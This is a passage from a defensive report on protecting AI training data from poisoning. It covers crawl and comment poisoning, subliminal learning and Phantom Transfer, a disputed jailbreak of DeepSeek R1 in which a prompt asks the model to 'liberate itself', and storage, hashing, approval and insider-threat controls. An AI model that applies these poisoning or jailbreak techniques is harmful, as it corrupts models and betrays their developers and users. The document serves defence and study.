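A general web crawl has no moderators and no trusted original to compare against, so deciding what to take in depends on judging the sources. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), measured how much Russian propaganda had reached Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies many training corpora. The Pravda network publishes huge numbers of pro-Kremlin articles and lists its pages in a form that suits crawlers. Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

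DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data, but its tests of models only partly support this. It gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the first sentence of an article by the Russian broadcaster RT, and the model completed the article almost word for word. The same test failed for another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab could not test Pravda because most of that material is newer than the model. Reproducing an article shows that the model was trained on it, perhaps many times, but is weak evidence that the model's other answers changed.

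NSA suggests a consensus rule for crawled data, under which a developer accepts an item (its example is an image with its caption) only if many websites carry it. The rule hinders a lone attacker. It suits text less well, because most useful web pages appear only once, and a network of sites that republish one another's articles can easily create false agreement.

The newest measurement concerns text that outsiders add to other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would survive into a training corpus. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release, replaced the comments they found with short poisoned questions and answers, and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering tools used for Olmo 3's data. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

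- 3.4% of pages had comments;
- 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text;
- 5.5% of those then passed the filters for format, language and quality.

The product is 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, which is feasible with automated posting. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of the crawl is more than all of Wikipedia, though the attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach that share. Some sites block bots in ways that a saved page doesn't show, so 3.4% may be too high.

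The figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents contained hundreds of random tokens. A comment of about 40 words may have less effect. Graf and colleagues trained their own models on comments that praised one company over a rival. With 0.001% of training tokens poisoned, a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the praised company in 63.7% of tests, against 52.5% for a clean model. Ordinary instruction tuning reduced the gap to 2.3 percentage points. At about 50 tokens per comment, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens would take about 10,000 comments, so the attacker would need to try nearly eight million pages for even this modest effect.

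Most of the proposed defences belong at intake. A developer can strip comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account, and flag text that appeared between two crawls of the same page. The developer has to do this before extracting the plain text, because plain text doesn't show whether the site's owner or a visitor wrote each part. Keeping the original page in quarantine makes this possible.

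### Did planted text reach DeepSeek R1?

The best-known claim of a real attack through public data rests on thin evidence. Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that Pliny the Liberator's text in public code repositories entered DeepSeek R1's training. They cite one source, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a post on the website of 0DIN, which runs a bug-bounty programme for generative AI. Pliny co-wrote this post, which is the only account of the claimed attack.

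The post's evidence is a single prompt, which asks the model to research what Pliny says about "liberating" AI models and then to liberate itself. The post reports that this got past DeepSeek R1's safety training without an internet connection, and concludes that the model must have learned the technique from Pliny's repository. It shows no training data and reports no control test, such as trying the same prompt with an invented name or on a model trained before the repository existed. A prompt that invites a model to play a liberated AI might work even if the model has read nothing by Pliny.

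A similar demonstration had a different explanation. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to misbehave using text seeded online months earlier, which Pliny said the model's search tool had fetched. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at Cato Networks, classed this as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in a document it reads while answering. He said the attack could become data poisoning if a model were trained on the same repositories.

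DeepSeek may well have trained on the repository, since it was public and code is standard training material, but nobody has shown that the text caused the behaviour. If DeepSeek kept records of which repositories it fetched and when, it could check in minutes whether it had trained on this one.

### Purchased and labelled data

A developer can at least demand records from a vendor. NSA advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset is free from known compromised data. Such a certificate covers only the compromises the vendor knows about, so an honest vendor with an infiltrated workforce could still certify compromised data.

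A vendor can more usefully certify facts about its own work, such as which worker wrote each answer and when, which subcontractors took part, and whether anyone used a language model. It can also sign the manifest. NSA also wants suppliers to describe their filters and provide test results. If every row includes a worker identifier, which can be a pseudonym, the buyer can cap each worker's share of the data, give some items to two unconnected workers and compare their answers, and remove everything a worker wrote if that worker later turns out to be hostile.

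Sampling gives some independent assurance. If a delivery of 100,000 examples contains 250 poisoned ones and a reviewer reads 500 at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned example is 1 − (1 − 0.0025)^500, or about 71%. With 100 poisoned examples, the chance falls to 39%. The reviewer still has to recognise the poisoned example. Sampling works well against crude attacks and careless work, but a reviewer would probably accept the bland answers that Draganov and colleagues produced.

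### User feedback

User feedback is harder to control because it comes from strangers and the pipeline may absorb it automatically. Stuart Millar of the security firm Rapid7, quoted in The Stack, cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a precedent. Users taught Tay to produce racist abuse soon after its release in 2016. The NSA says organisations should apply the same security standards to user feedback as to other training data.

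Per-account limits reduce the influence of a small group. Suppose the example developer collects a million ratings a month, and 50 hostile accounts submit 2,000 each, or 10% of the total. If the developer uses at most 20 ratings from any account, and few honest users exceed that, the same group supplies 1,000 ratings, or about 0.1%. It would need 5,000 accounts to regain its old volume. The limit is less effective when accounts are easy to open, so a developer might use ratings only from accounts that are several months old or belong to paying customers.

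Limiting volume protects best against attacks whose success depends on their share of the data. If users' conversations become training examples, 1,000 of them could be more than enough to plant a backdoor with a rare trigger. If only their ratings are used, users have less control over the text, but they can still coax an answer out of the model and then rate it highly.

A delay buffer holds feedback for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, before any training job can read it. During that time the abuse team may close fraudulent accounts, and the intake program then drops everything those accounts sent. The program can also compare the month's ratings with earlier ones and flag a sudden rise in approval on one subject. The delay slows improvement, because training jobs can't use complaints about a new model's faults for a month, though engineers can read them immediately.

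### Synthetic data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. This text can carry traits that no reader would notice, even though it can seem the safest source because developers often run the generator themselves. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they named subliminal learning. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, say, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The output never mentioned cats, but a "student" model fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes picked up the obsession and named cats as its favourite animal.

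Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small open model from the Qwen family. Another team later found it in one of Google's Gemma models. Researchers dispute how widely it applies. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, an inexpensive fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, developers who update all of a model's weights may face less risk from this effect. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the results on its models harder to interpret.

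Phantom Transfer, the attack by Draganov and colleagues, has a similar effect in practice, passing on a preference through text that filters do not flag. The preference can also be conditional. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a dataset that made models more favorable toward Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan, although the reverse pairing failed.

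Since inspection can miss such traits, the intake record has to identify the generator by more than the model's name. In both experiments the teacher was an ordinary model, and the trait came from a hidden instruction in its prompt. The record should therefore include the full system prompt, because a reviewer who saw nothing wrong with a list of numbers would still question a prompt about loving cats. It should also include a hash of the generator's weights (or the provider's exact version name, if the developer rents the model), the sampling settings, the script and the account that ran it.

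Some developers use a model to rewrite web pages and improve their quality, and the rewritten pages need the same record. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed poison made of nonsense strings or repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the planted claims about companies survived, reworded by the developer's model, which became their immediate source. Each rewritten document should therefore keep a link to the hash of the original page, so that a search for everything derived from a bad website also finds the rewritten copies.

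## Storing datasets so that changes are blocked or visible

After a developer accepts a dataset, it may sit in storage for months before a model trains on it. In the example pipeline, four administrators and the backup service can edit the shards during that time. The developer can block edits for a fixed period or make them leave evidence. It needs to do both, because whoever administers the blocking settings may be able to turn them off, and evidence helps only if a program checks it before the model trains on the altered data.

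### Storage that refuses changes

Write-once, read-many storage lets programs create and read files but not alter or delete them. Microsoft's Azure cloud has a retention policy that protects data this way for as long as the customer specifies. Amazon's version, S3 Object Lock, has two modes. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says that in compliance mode no user can overwrite or delete a locked file or shorten its retention period, not even the root user who owns the account. In governance mode, anyone with a particular permission can bypass the lock. An intruder with an administrator's password could probably obtain that permission, so governance mode mainly prevents mistakes.

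Compliance mode has gaps too. It doesn't prevent edits made before a file is locked, so the intake program should lock files as it writes them. Closing the account may also end the lock. *Use Object Lock to protect data* explains that Akamai's locks last until the retention period expires or somebody deletes the account. Microsoft prevents customers from deleting a storage account that contains a locked policy, but a policy that an administrator hasn't yet locked doesn't prevent deletion.

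An attacker can also change what jobs read while leaving the locked file intact. The lock protects one version of a file, so if the attacker uploads another version under the same name, a job that requests the latest version gets the new one. A plain delete command also works on a locked file. As AWS explains, it removes no data but adds a "delete marker", which hides the file from ordinary folder listings. A training job that reads whatever is listed in the folder could then silently skip the shard that trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Jobs should therefore work from a manifest that names every file and version.

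### Evidence of a change

Hashes, signed manifests and logs don't stop anyone from editing a file, but they reveal the edit to whoever checks. Each control has a different weakness:

| Control | What it does | Who can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance-mode lock | Blocks changes by ordinary users | Anyone who has or can obtain the bypass permission |
| Compliance-mode lock | Blocks changes by every user until it expires | Someone who edits the data before the lock, or points the job at another file |
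| Hashes stored beside the data | Reveal accidental damage and careless edits | Anyone who can write to the same folder |
| Signed manifest | Reveals edits by anyone without the signing key | Someone who steals the key, or restores an old dataset with its old, valid manifest |
| Append-only log, with copies held elsewhere | Reveals replaced, backdated or missing manifests | Someone who controls the log and every copy, or registers a bad dataset through the normal procedure |

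Public datasets often have weaker protection than any of these. Stokes and colleagues observed in 2021 that training data rarely came with more than an MD5 hash on a website. MD5 is an old hash function, and attackers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. A malicious supplier could submit a harmless file for inspection and later replace it with a harmful one that has the same hash. Nobody has publicly produced two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

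### A Merkle tree from four shards

A Merkle tree, or hash tree, condenses the hashes of many files into one. Take four shards A, B, C and D, and write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings:

1. Hash each shard: a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D).
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair: p = H(a ‖ b) and q = H(c ‖ d).
3. Join and hash the results to get the root: r = H(p ‖ q).

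Any edit to shard C changes its hash c, which changes q, which changes r. A machine with a trusted copy of r can check C using only d and p, without seeing the other shards. It hashes C to get c, joins c with d and hashes the pair to get q, then joins p with q and hashes that pair. If the result is r, shard C is unchanged.

Each doubling of the number of shards adds one hash to this proof. The example pipeline has 1,048,576 (2^20) shards, so a proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. Tree nodes can have more than two branches, but a proof must then include all the siblings at each level, as *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) explains. With 16 branches per node, the example tree would have five levels instead of 20, but each proof would grow to 75 hashes.

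A plain list of the shards' hashes would take up only 34 MB, so a developer that checks only its own shards could sign that list and skip the tree. The tree is more useful if the developer hashes each document separately. At four bytes per token and roughly 1,000 tokens per document, the corpus holds about 26 billion documents. A list of their hashes would take up 840 GB, but proving that any one document belongs to the dataset takes only 35 hashes, or 1,120 bytes. The developer could also give that proof to an outsider without handing over the rest of the dataset. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes pricing training text by its usefulness, relies on this property. It cautions that the method establishes the integrity of the records but does not prove that the training was carried out correctly.

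The tree protects only what goes into its leaves. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, each leaf includes the item's position, so swapping two items changes the root. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), Dahme trained a small network to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings. Relabelling 48 truck recordings as cars made the network misclassify 95.7% of trucks, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Relabelling does not change the hashes of the sound files, so each of Dahme's leaves combines a recording's identifier and label with the hashes of its files.

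Dahme's result is only weak evidence about how easy such attacks are, because the 48 recordings were about a quarter of the trucks in the training set and he tested a single small architecture with three random seeds. The accuracy figures are also slightly puzzling. Trucks made up 2.7% of the recordings, so if the clean model had recognised most of them, misclassifying nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points.

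### Keeping the root away from the storage administrators

An administrator who edits a shard can recompute the 20 hashes above it and replace the root in well under a second. Every shard would then match the new root. The training job therefore has to check the data against a root that the administrator could not have replaced.

A signature on the manifest makes changes to the dataset detectable if the signing key is kept outside the storage system and the training job also gets the matching public key from outside it. The signature does not stop an administrator from restoring last year's dataset together with last year's manifest, because the old signature is still valid. The approved settings for a training run should therefore specify the exact root hash the job must find. Access rules determine who may approve a new root hash.

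An append-only log records every root in order, so that an old one cannot pass as the newest. The log's operator might rewrite it or show different versions to different people, but the security team and an outside auditor can detect this by keeping copies of its latest hash. *OVIG* publishes the roots on a blockchain, while the training data, checkpoints and optimiser states stay in ordinary storage. A public ledger is hard for any one company to rewrite, but a developer that worries only about its own staff can get most of the benefit by sending the log's latest 32-byte hash to an auditor.

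### Checking hashes when the job reads the data

Rehashing the example pipeline's 105 TB takes about 29 hours on one core, assuming each core hashes 1 GB per second. On 64 cores, it takes about 27 minutes if storage can supply 64 GB per second, but almost three hours if storage can supply only 10 GB per second.

A full check before training finds damage before the developer commits thousands of GPUs, but the pretraining run then lasts 90 days. An administrator could wait for the check to finish and then edit a shard that the job will not reach until the second month. Checking each shard as the job reads it would catch that edit. If the run reads the corpus once, it needs a new shard every 7.4 seconds on average, and hashing one takes a tenth of a second, so the checks would occupy less than 2% of one core.

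The program must load the data into memory, hash it there, and train on those same bytes. If it hashes a file on disk and then reads the file again for training, an attacker can change the file between the two reads. Jobs that read small pieces from many shards need a hash for each piece. With 1 MB pieces, the example tree would have about 105 million leaves and proofs of 27 hashes.

A mismatch may come from disk or network corruption rather than an attack, and stopping a large cluster for every faulty disk would be expensive. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing copies in separate locations and rehashing them periodically. If one copy of a shard fails the check, the job can fetch another and continue if that copy matches the root. The developer should keep the rejected file, since a few flipped bits suggest a hardware fault, while a well-formed new document suggests an intruder.

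### Versioned snapshots

Datasets change legitimately as engineers remove duplicates or correct labels. A developer can store snapshots, which are fixed versions of the whole dataset, in less space by using each shard's hash as its file name and never overwriting a shard. Each snapshot is then a manifest listing its shards, and a shard that appears in several snapshots is stored only once. If 1% of the example pipeline's shards change each month, 12 monthly snapshots occupy about 116 TB, compared with 1,260 TB for 12 full copies.

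The saving depends on how the developer packs the shards. If documents run end to end across shards, deleting a document from the first shard shifts the text in all the others and changes every hash. Leaving the affected shard slightly short avoids this.

Merkle trees make snapshots quick to compare. If two root hashes differ, a program compares the two hashes below each root and follows only the branches that differ. It can find one altered shard among a million with about 40 comparisons.

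Cloud services also keep versions of individual files. Under Microsoft's *Version-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*, a deleted or overwritten file becomes a previous version and keeps its retention policy. This helps with recovery, but the developer still needs a manifest to know which file versions belong together. lakeFS adds version control like that used in software development to cloud storage, so a job can request a particular version of a whole dataset. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) object in *Atlas* that lakeFS does not help outsiders who later receive the data to verify where it came from.

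### VAMP and the systems that followed

The signed manifests that Stokes and colleagues proposed in 2021 belong to VAMP, an early design that covers the whole path from dataset to finished model. Its manifests cover the validation and test sets as well as the training data, all with their labels, and the packages and containers that the training software needs as well as its source code. VAMP works as follows:

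1. The dataset's creator hashes the data whole or in pieces, and lists the hashes in a manifest with a description of the dataset.
2. The creator signs the manifest, using a certificate from an authority like those that vouch for secure websites, and stores it inside the dataset file, beside it or in VAMP's online database.
3. VAMP enters the manifest or its hash in an append-only ledger, which returns a signed receipt. Anyone with the receipt can confirm the entry without contacting the ledger.
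4. The model's developer checks the signatures and hashes before training, or throughout the run if the data arrives as a stream.
5. The developer signs a manifest for the finished model, with links back to the manifests of everything that went into it.

The ledger records the order in which manifests arrived. A signature alone cannot establish this order reliably, because its date comes from the signer's own clock, which an attacker can set wrong. Checking data during training is more awkward, because models learn from small batches of examples and engineers often choose the batch size by experiment. A creator who wants to supply a hash for each batch must compute a separate set of hashes for every batch size the engineers might use.

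A link between manifests also doesn't prove that one file was derived from another. VAMP extends a system for authenticating news photos and video, and the paper on that system, *AMP* (2020), warns that a file may be unrelated to the original named in its manifest. In a training pipeline, a signed record that a filter produced one dataset from another shows who made that claim. Verifying the claim requires running the filter again and comparing the hashes.

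The 2021 preprint of the VAMP paper assumes that VAMP's own computers, database, ledger and certificate authorities are secure. The later version doesn't state this assumption, but the design still depends on it. For example, an attacker inside a certificate authority could obtain a certificate in a dataset creator's name and sign poisoned data as that creator.

Stokes and colleagues report no measurements of VAMP's overhead and refer readers to *AMP* for the ledger's performance. In *AMP*'s tests, the ledger accepted between about 30,000 and 57,000 entries per second, with average delays of 80 to 248 milliseconds, depending on the hardware and the number and location of the machines. Even at the slowest rate, it could register every shard in the example pipeline separately in 35 seconds. Each test entry contained only a hash and a short copyright notice, so the results don't include the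 time needed to hash the data, manage the keys and check everything before training.

Later systems kept the signed manifests and the log but trusted fewer of the machines. Stokes and colleagues had hoped that C2PA, a standard for signed records of how someone made and edited a photo or video, would be extended to cover machine learning. Atlas, which Spoczynski and colleagues built at Intel Labs, uses C2PA manifests for datasets and models. It stores them in a modified version of Rekor, an append-only log for software signatures. Atlas treats cloud companies and dataset hosts as possible attackers, so it runs the pipeline's code in trusted execution environments, which isolate programs from the machine's operator. It still trusts the log's operator and the chip maker.

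Spoczynski and colleagues found that Atlas added less than 8% to training time, most of it spent generating manifests. They call these tests preliminary, and they only fine-tuned small models. An extra 8% would add a week to the example pretraining run, but the overhead on a large GPU cluster could be quite different.

### The 2025 guidance from NSA, CISA and their partners

Guidance published in May 2025 by the US agencies NSA and CISA and their foreign partners recommends similar measures. After an organisation signs a dataset on arrival, each person who later revises it should sign their own revision. A signed, append-only ledger should record every change, so that no single party can alter the data undetected. If someone transforms an item, for example by cropping an image, and keeps the result, the organisation should store that result as a new entry and document the change. This preserves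 the original, so an investigator can tell whether poison arrived with the data or came from a later transformation.

The guidance also tells organisations to check the database's certificate whenever they access the database for a training run. If the check fails, they should abort the training and audit the whole database. The guidance doesn't specify what the certificate covers. A certificate that only identifies the database server would stay valid after an administrator edited a row, so the check should include the dataset's root hash.

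Both NSA and Dahme recommend signatures that quantum computers could not break. Provenance records may have to last a decade or more, and someone with a future quantum computer could forge a manifest that appears to date from today. A log would still provide some protection, because outsiders' copies of the log would have no entry for the forged manifest from its supposed date.

### What immutable storage costs

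Keeping every transformed version of a dataset multiplies the storage needed. If the example developer keeps the filtered text, a deduplicated version and the tokenised shards that the model reads, each takes about 105 TB. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, the two additional versions would cost about $4,200 a month. Keeping the 1,050 TB that arrived before filtering would add $21,000 a month. These costs are small compared with the cost of training a 70-billion-parameter model, though a second copy of everything in another location would double them.

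Corrections also become slower. To fix one wrong label, an engineer has to write a new shard and get the new root approved and signed. The computation takes less than a second, but the approval might take a day. A run already in progress keeps reading the old snapshot unless someone authorises a switch. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of their proposed controls reduce productivity enough to discourage companies from adopting them. If the procedure is too slow, engineers may start working from private copies that nobody checks.

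If a locked snapshot turns out to contain poison, the developer cannot delete the snapshot until the lock expires. The developer can instead publish a clean snapshot and add the old one's root to a list of roots that every training job must reject. Similarly, nobody can remove an entry from the ledger in *AMP*, so a publisher withdraws a manifest by adding a revocation. Users can extend a compliance lock but not shorten it, so the developer might lock the data for 120 days at the start of a 90-day run and extend the lock if the run is late.

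### Duties to delete personal data

Privacy law can require a company to delete data that a storage lock prevents it from deleting. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can often demand that a company erase their data, and the company normally has a month to respond. A developer that had locked users' conversations for five years could not comply by deleting them in the ordinary way. NSA recommends append-only databases only "where feasible" and accepts that organisations may need to delete older data that is no longer relevant, but it does not mention erasure requests.

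One remedy is to use short locks, or none, for personal data and keep only the hashes permanently. If each record has its own leaf in the Merkle tree, the developer can delete a record and leave its hash in place. The other records can still be verified, because their proofs use the deleted record's hash, not its content. However, an attacker can recover a short record from its hash by hashing every possible value until one matches. A computer that tries a billion hashes a second would test all 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers in ten seconds. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, and destroying that number along with the record.

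Data that needs a longer lock can be encrypted before it is stored, with a different key for each record. The keys are kept in a separate store that allows deletion. Destroying a key makes its record unreadable but doesn't change the encrypted bytes, so their hash still matches and the tree remains valid. NSA lists the same technique, called cryptographic erase, for wiping whole drives before reuse or disposal.

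Training jobs need the decrypted text, so readable copies may remain in caches and tokenised shards after a key is deleted. The developer must also delete the key from backups of the key store. Separate keys for 26 billion web documents would fill about 840 GB, and the developer would still have to find every page that mentions the person, so this method suits user feedback and labelled data better than web text. An attacker could also remove examples from training by deleting their keys, without changing the locked files, so the developer should log key deletions as carefully as changes to the data.

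Destroying a key doesn't change a model that has already trained on the record and may have memorised parts of it. Some regulators may also not accept the encrypted record as erased, because it still exists and could be read if someone broke the cipher.

Erasure can also destroy evidence. A malicious user could submit poisoned feedback, wait until a model had trained on it, and then demand its deletion. One of the European law's exceptions, for legal claims, might let the developer keep the records, but probably only if the developer already suspected the user.

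## Deciding who may change data, code and filters

Locked storage and signed manifests protect a dataset only from people who lack permission to replace it. In the example pipeline, 40 people can write to some part of the system, and a training job accepts any dataset whose root hash appears in its approved settings. The developer must therefore decide who may approve a new root hash and who may change the programs that produce the data.

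The usual starting point is least privilege, giving each person or program only the access its task needs. In an outline for adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation already applies the catalogue's moderate baseline, which includes least privilege and separation of duties. A developer that adopts only the AI-specific additions would therefore miss both.

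### Roles for the 40 writers

The example developer could divide its staff like this:

| Role | People | May | May not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | 5 | Add files to quarantine | Edit files after arrival or admit them to a dataset |
| Curating | 12 | Propose dataset versions, label corrections and filter code | Publish them |
| Approving | 4 | Approve or reject proposals | Approve their own proposals or publish anything alone |
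| Training | 10 | Start jobs on approved datasets | Write to any dataset |
| Evaluating | 3 | Maintain and run the tests | Change the weights they test |
| Releasing | 2 | Deploy approved weights | Create or alter weights |
| Administering | 4 | Keep the machines running | Open or change data without temporary permission |

The approvers are two senior engineers from filtering and two senior researchers from post-training. Nobody edits a published dataset by hand. A small publishing program writes each new version once that version has the required approvals, and only the program's account can write to the approved store. This makes the program a valuable target, so it should run on its own machine and do nothing else.

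Training jobs need to read data but never to change it. When the scheduler starts a job, it can issue a credential that lets the job read one approved dataset version and add checkpoints to one folder. If the credential lasts an hour and the scheduler keeps renewing it during the 90-day run, someone who steals a copy can read the data for up to an hour but can't alter it. The job shouldn't be able to overwrite old checkpoints, so that an intruder inside the job can't damage them. The intruder could still save a bad new checkpoint.

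Administrators should have no standing access to data. When a disk fails, for example, an administrator asks for access to that machine, a colleague approves, and the credential expires after two hours. The machine sends a record of every command to a log that administrators can't edit. The developer can keep an emergency credential for when no colleague answers, and alert the whole security team whenever someone uses it.

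Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026) describes a case in Beijing, where a company told one department in the summer of 2024 to move its files off a server cluster that it would no longer be entitled to use. Four weeks after the last notice, an engineer logged in with his old password and used the highest administrator rights to delete another department's folder. Staff noticed 17 hours later, after the command had destroyed 89 TB of files, including training material and models. At that speed, deleting the example pipeline's 105 TB would take about 20 hours. Prosecutors said the engineer wanted the space to run an acquaintance's model, and a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison. The company could have prevented the deletion by cancelling his old password.

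### Two approvals for each change

Multi-party authorisation means that a change takes effect only after two or more people approve it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for changes to datasets, updates to filters and the deployment of new models. Changes to training settings need the same approval, because those settings determine which dataset a training job reads.

In the example pipeline, two of the four approvers must sign the hash of the version they reviewed. If anyone alters the proposal afterwards, its hash changes and the approvals no longer count. This prevents an author from using approvals for a harmless draft to get a harmful one accepted.

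The rule must also cover the code of every program that writes to the dataset. The approval system's settings need the same protection, because anyone who can reduce the required number of approvals from two to one can bypass the rule.

### What an approver needs to see

An approver who sees only an old hash and a new one learns that something changed, but not what. The review tool should summarise the differences between the two versions in plain terms, including how many records the change adds, removes and alters, who supplied them, and how much each source's share of the dataset changes. Whoever proposes the change shouldn't write this summary, because a malicious person would leave out the harmful edits.

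The tool should also select records at random from those that changed. Suppose an intruder alters 300 rows in a fine-tuning set of 2.1 million. A reviewer who reads 500 random rows from the whole set has only a 6.9% chance of seeing an altered one, but a tool that displays only the changes would show all 300. If the intruder hid them among 100,000 legitimate corrections, a random sample of 500 changed rows would have a 78% chance of including at least one bad row. Requiring separate proposals for unrelated changes makes it harder to hide bad rows this way.

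For filter code, the tool can run the old and new filters on the same documents and list those that only one filter accepts. A line that exempts one website may look like a routine bug fix, but an approver would probably question 40,000 newly accepted pages from that site. The test documents should include recent material that the author hasn't seen, because an author who knows the test set can write an exemption that affects none of those documents. For training settings, the tool can list every difference from the last approved run and explain its effect. For example, raising a source's share of the training mixture from 0.1% to 1% makes the model train on that source ten times as often.

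The approver must not have written the change, and ideally should not report to the person who did. Approvers also need enough time. If staff propose 20 changes a day and each change needs two 15-minute approvals, the work takes ten hours a day, or two and a half hours for each of four approvers. The developer can reduce this by exempting small experiments, as long as nothing from them can enter a released model without approval.

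### How much the two-person rule helps

Suppose each account has a 0.5% chance per year of falling under an attacker's control. This is an illustrative figure, and the true rate depends on the staff and who wants to attack them. With p for that chance and n for the number of accounts, the chance that the attacker gets at least one account is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

and the chance of getting at least two is

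1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

The first formula applies if each person can act alone, and the second if two people must agree.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance that an attacker can change the data |
|---|---|
| 40 people, each acting alone | 18.2% |
| 40 people, two must agree | 1.7% |
| Four people, each acting alone | 2.0% |
| Four people, two must agree | 0.015% |

Cutting the number of people with write access from 40 to four reduces the risk about as much as keeping all 40 and requiring two to approve each change. Doing both lowers the risk to about one in 6,700 a year. The calculation slightly overstates the risk because it counts two accounts stolen in the same year even if the developer recovered the first before the second was stolen.

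This estimate is much too optimistic in another way, because it assumes that the accounts fail independently. If each of the four administrators can reset an approver's password, an attacker who controls one administrator can take over two approvers. The yearly risk then returns to 2.0%, the same as for four people acting alone. The developer can avoid this by requiring two administrators to agree to any reset, or by giving approvers physical security keys that no administrator can replace alone.

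One phishing campaign can also reach all the approvers at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a campaign that has a 20% chance of deceiving each approver. Such campaigns would contribute 0.2 percentage points of each account's 0.5% risk, with the rest coming from unrelated causes. The chance of losing two accounts rises to 0.19%, about 13 times the original figure, even though each account's own risk is unchanged.

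Careless approval does more damage. If an attacker controls one account and the second approver accepts a bad change half the time, the risk is about 1.0% a year. That rate of acceptance may be realistic for subtly flawed code, since human auditors in Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* located planted flaws only about half the time. An approver who accepts everything provides no protection. The security team can measure how often approvers accept bad changes by occasionally submitting changes with planted faults and withdrawing them before they take effect.

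### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, fired an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a research project's training jobs. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports social media claims that he caused up to $10 million in damage. ByteDance said reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars and 8,000 affected GPUs were seriously exaggerated, and that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected.

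According to an internal ByteDance notice, the interference took place in June and July 2024, and the intern, Tian Keyu, was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. The company sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology, Chen reported in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*.

The court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, for breach of contract. It rejected the 8-million-yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the higher court had not ruled by mid-October 2026.

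Several of Tian's former colleagues made much broader allegations that month. Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026) summarises their statement, which five of them support by name. They say the sabotage began in March and that Tian first added random noise to the weights of a text-processing model that a colleague's project relied on. They say he later used administrator rights to alter the shared copy of PyTorch, the software library that ran the training, and reset the files' modification dates. One change, they say, doubled the size of the training updates while the logs showed normal values.

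Another alleged change made a process occasionally ignore messages from the others, which froze the whole job. The chance of ignoring any given message was between one in 2¹⁸ and one in 2²¹. At one in 2²⁰, a job with 1,000 processes that each exchange one message per step would freeze about every 1,050 steps, or every 2.3 hours at the example pipeline's speed. Huxiu notes that Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3, or about one every three hours, so faults like these could easily be mistaken for failing hardware.

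Tian disputes this account. He says he stopped another intern's jobs about five times over ten days because that intern was taking computing time from colleagues, and that he never touched anyone else's experiments. He had not responded to the new allegations when ifeng published its report. ifeng checked the public profiles of three signatories and found that two were joint first authors of the affected video project. This helps confirm who they are but does not corroborate their claims. In December 2024, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award* had already alleged five months of sabotage, but its allegations may come from the same people.

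If the colleagues are right, a two-person rule for datasets would not have helped much, because most of the alleged changes were to software on the training machines. Removing administrator rights from researchers and making the shared software read-only would have blocked those changes. A hash check would have exposed the altered text-processing model. The colleagues say its problems disappeared when the project's author downloaded a fresh copy. Login records eventually helped when a colleague found altered code on one machine on 30 July, and its records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had logged in.

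Tian's version also suggests that access control failed. He says the other intern had administrator rights and had been stopping people's jobs, and he admits doing the same in return. A scheduler that lets only a job's owner and the operators on duty stop it would have prevented both interns from stopping other people's jobs.

### Closer checks on people with wider access

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), published by the American research organisation RAND, sets out a widely used scale for protecting AI models. It defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably stop. Levels 1 and 2 cover amateurs and professional opportunists, level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 adds ordinary operations by leading state agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) develops requirements for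 level 5, which is meant to withstand the same agencies' highest-priority operations.

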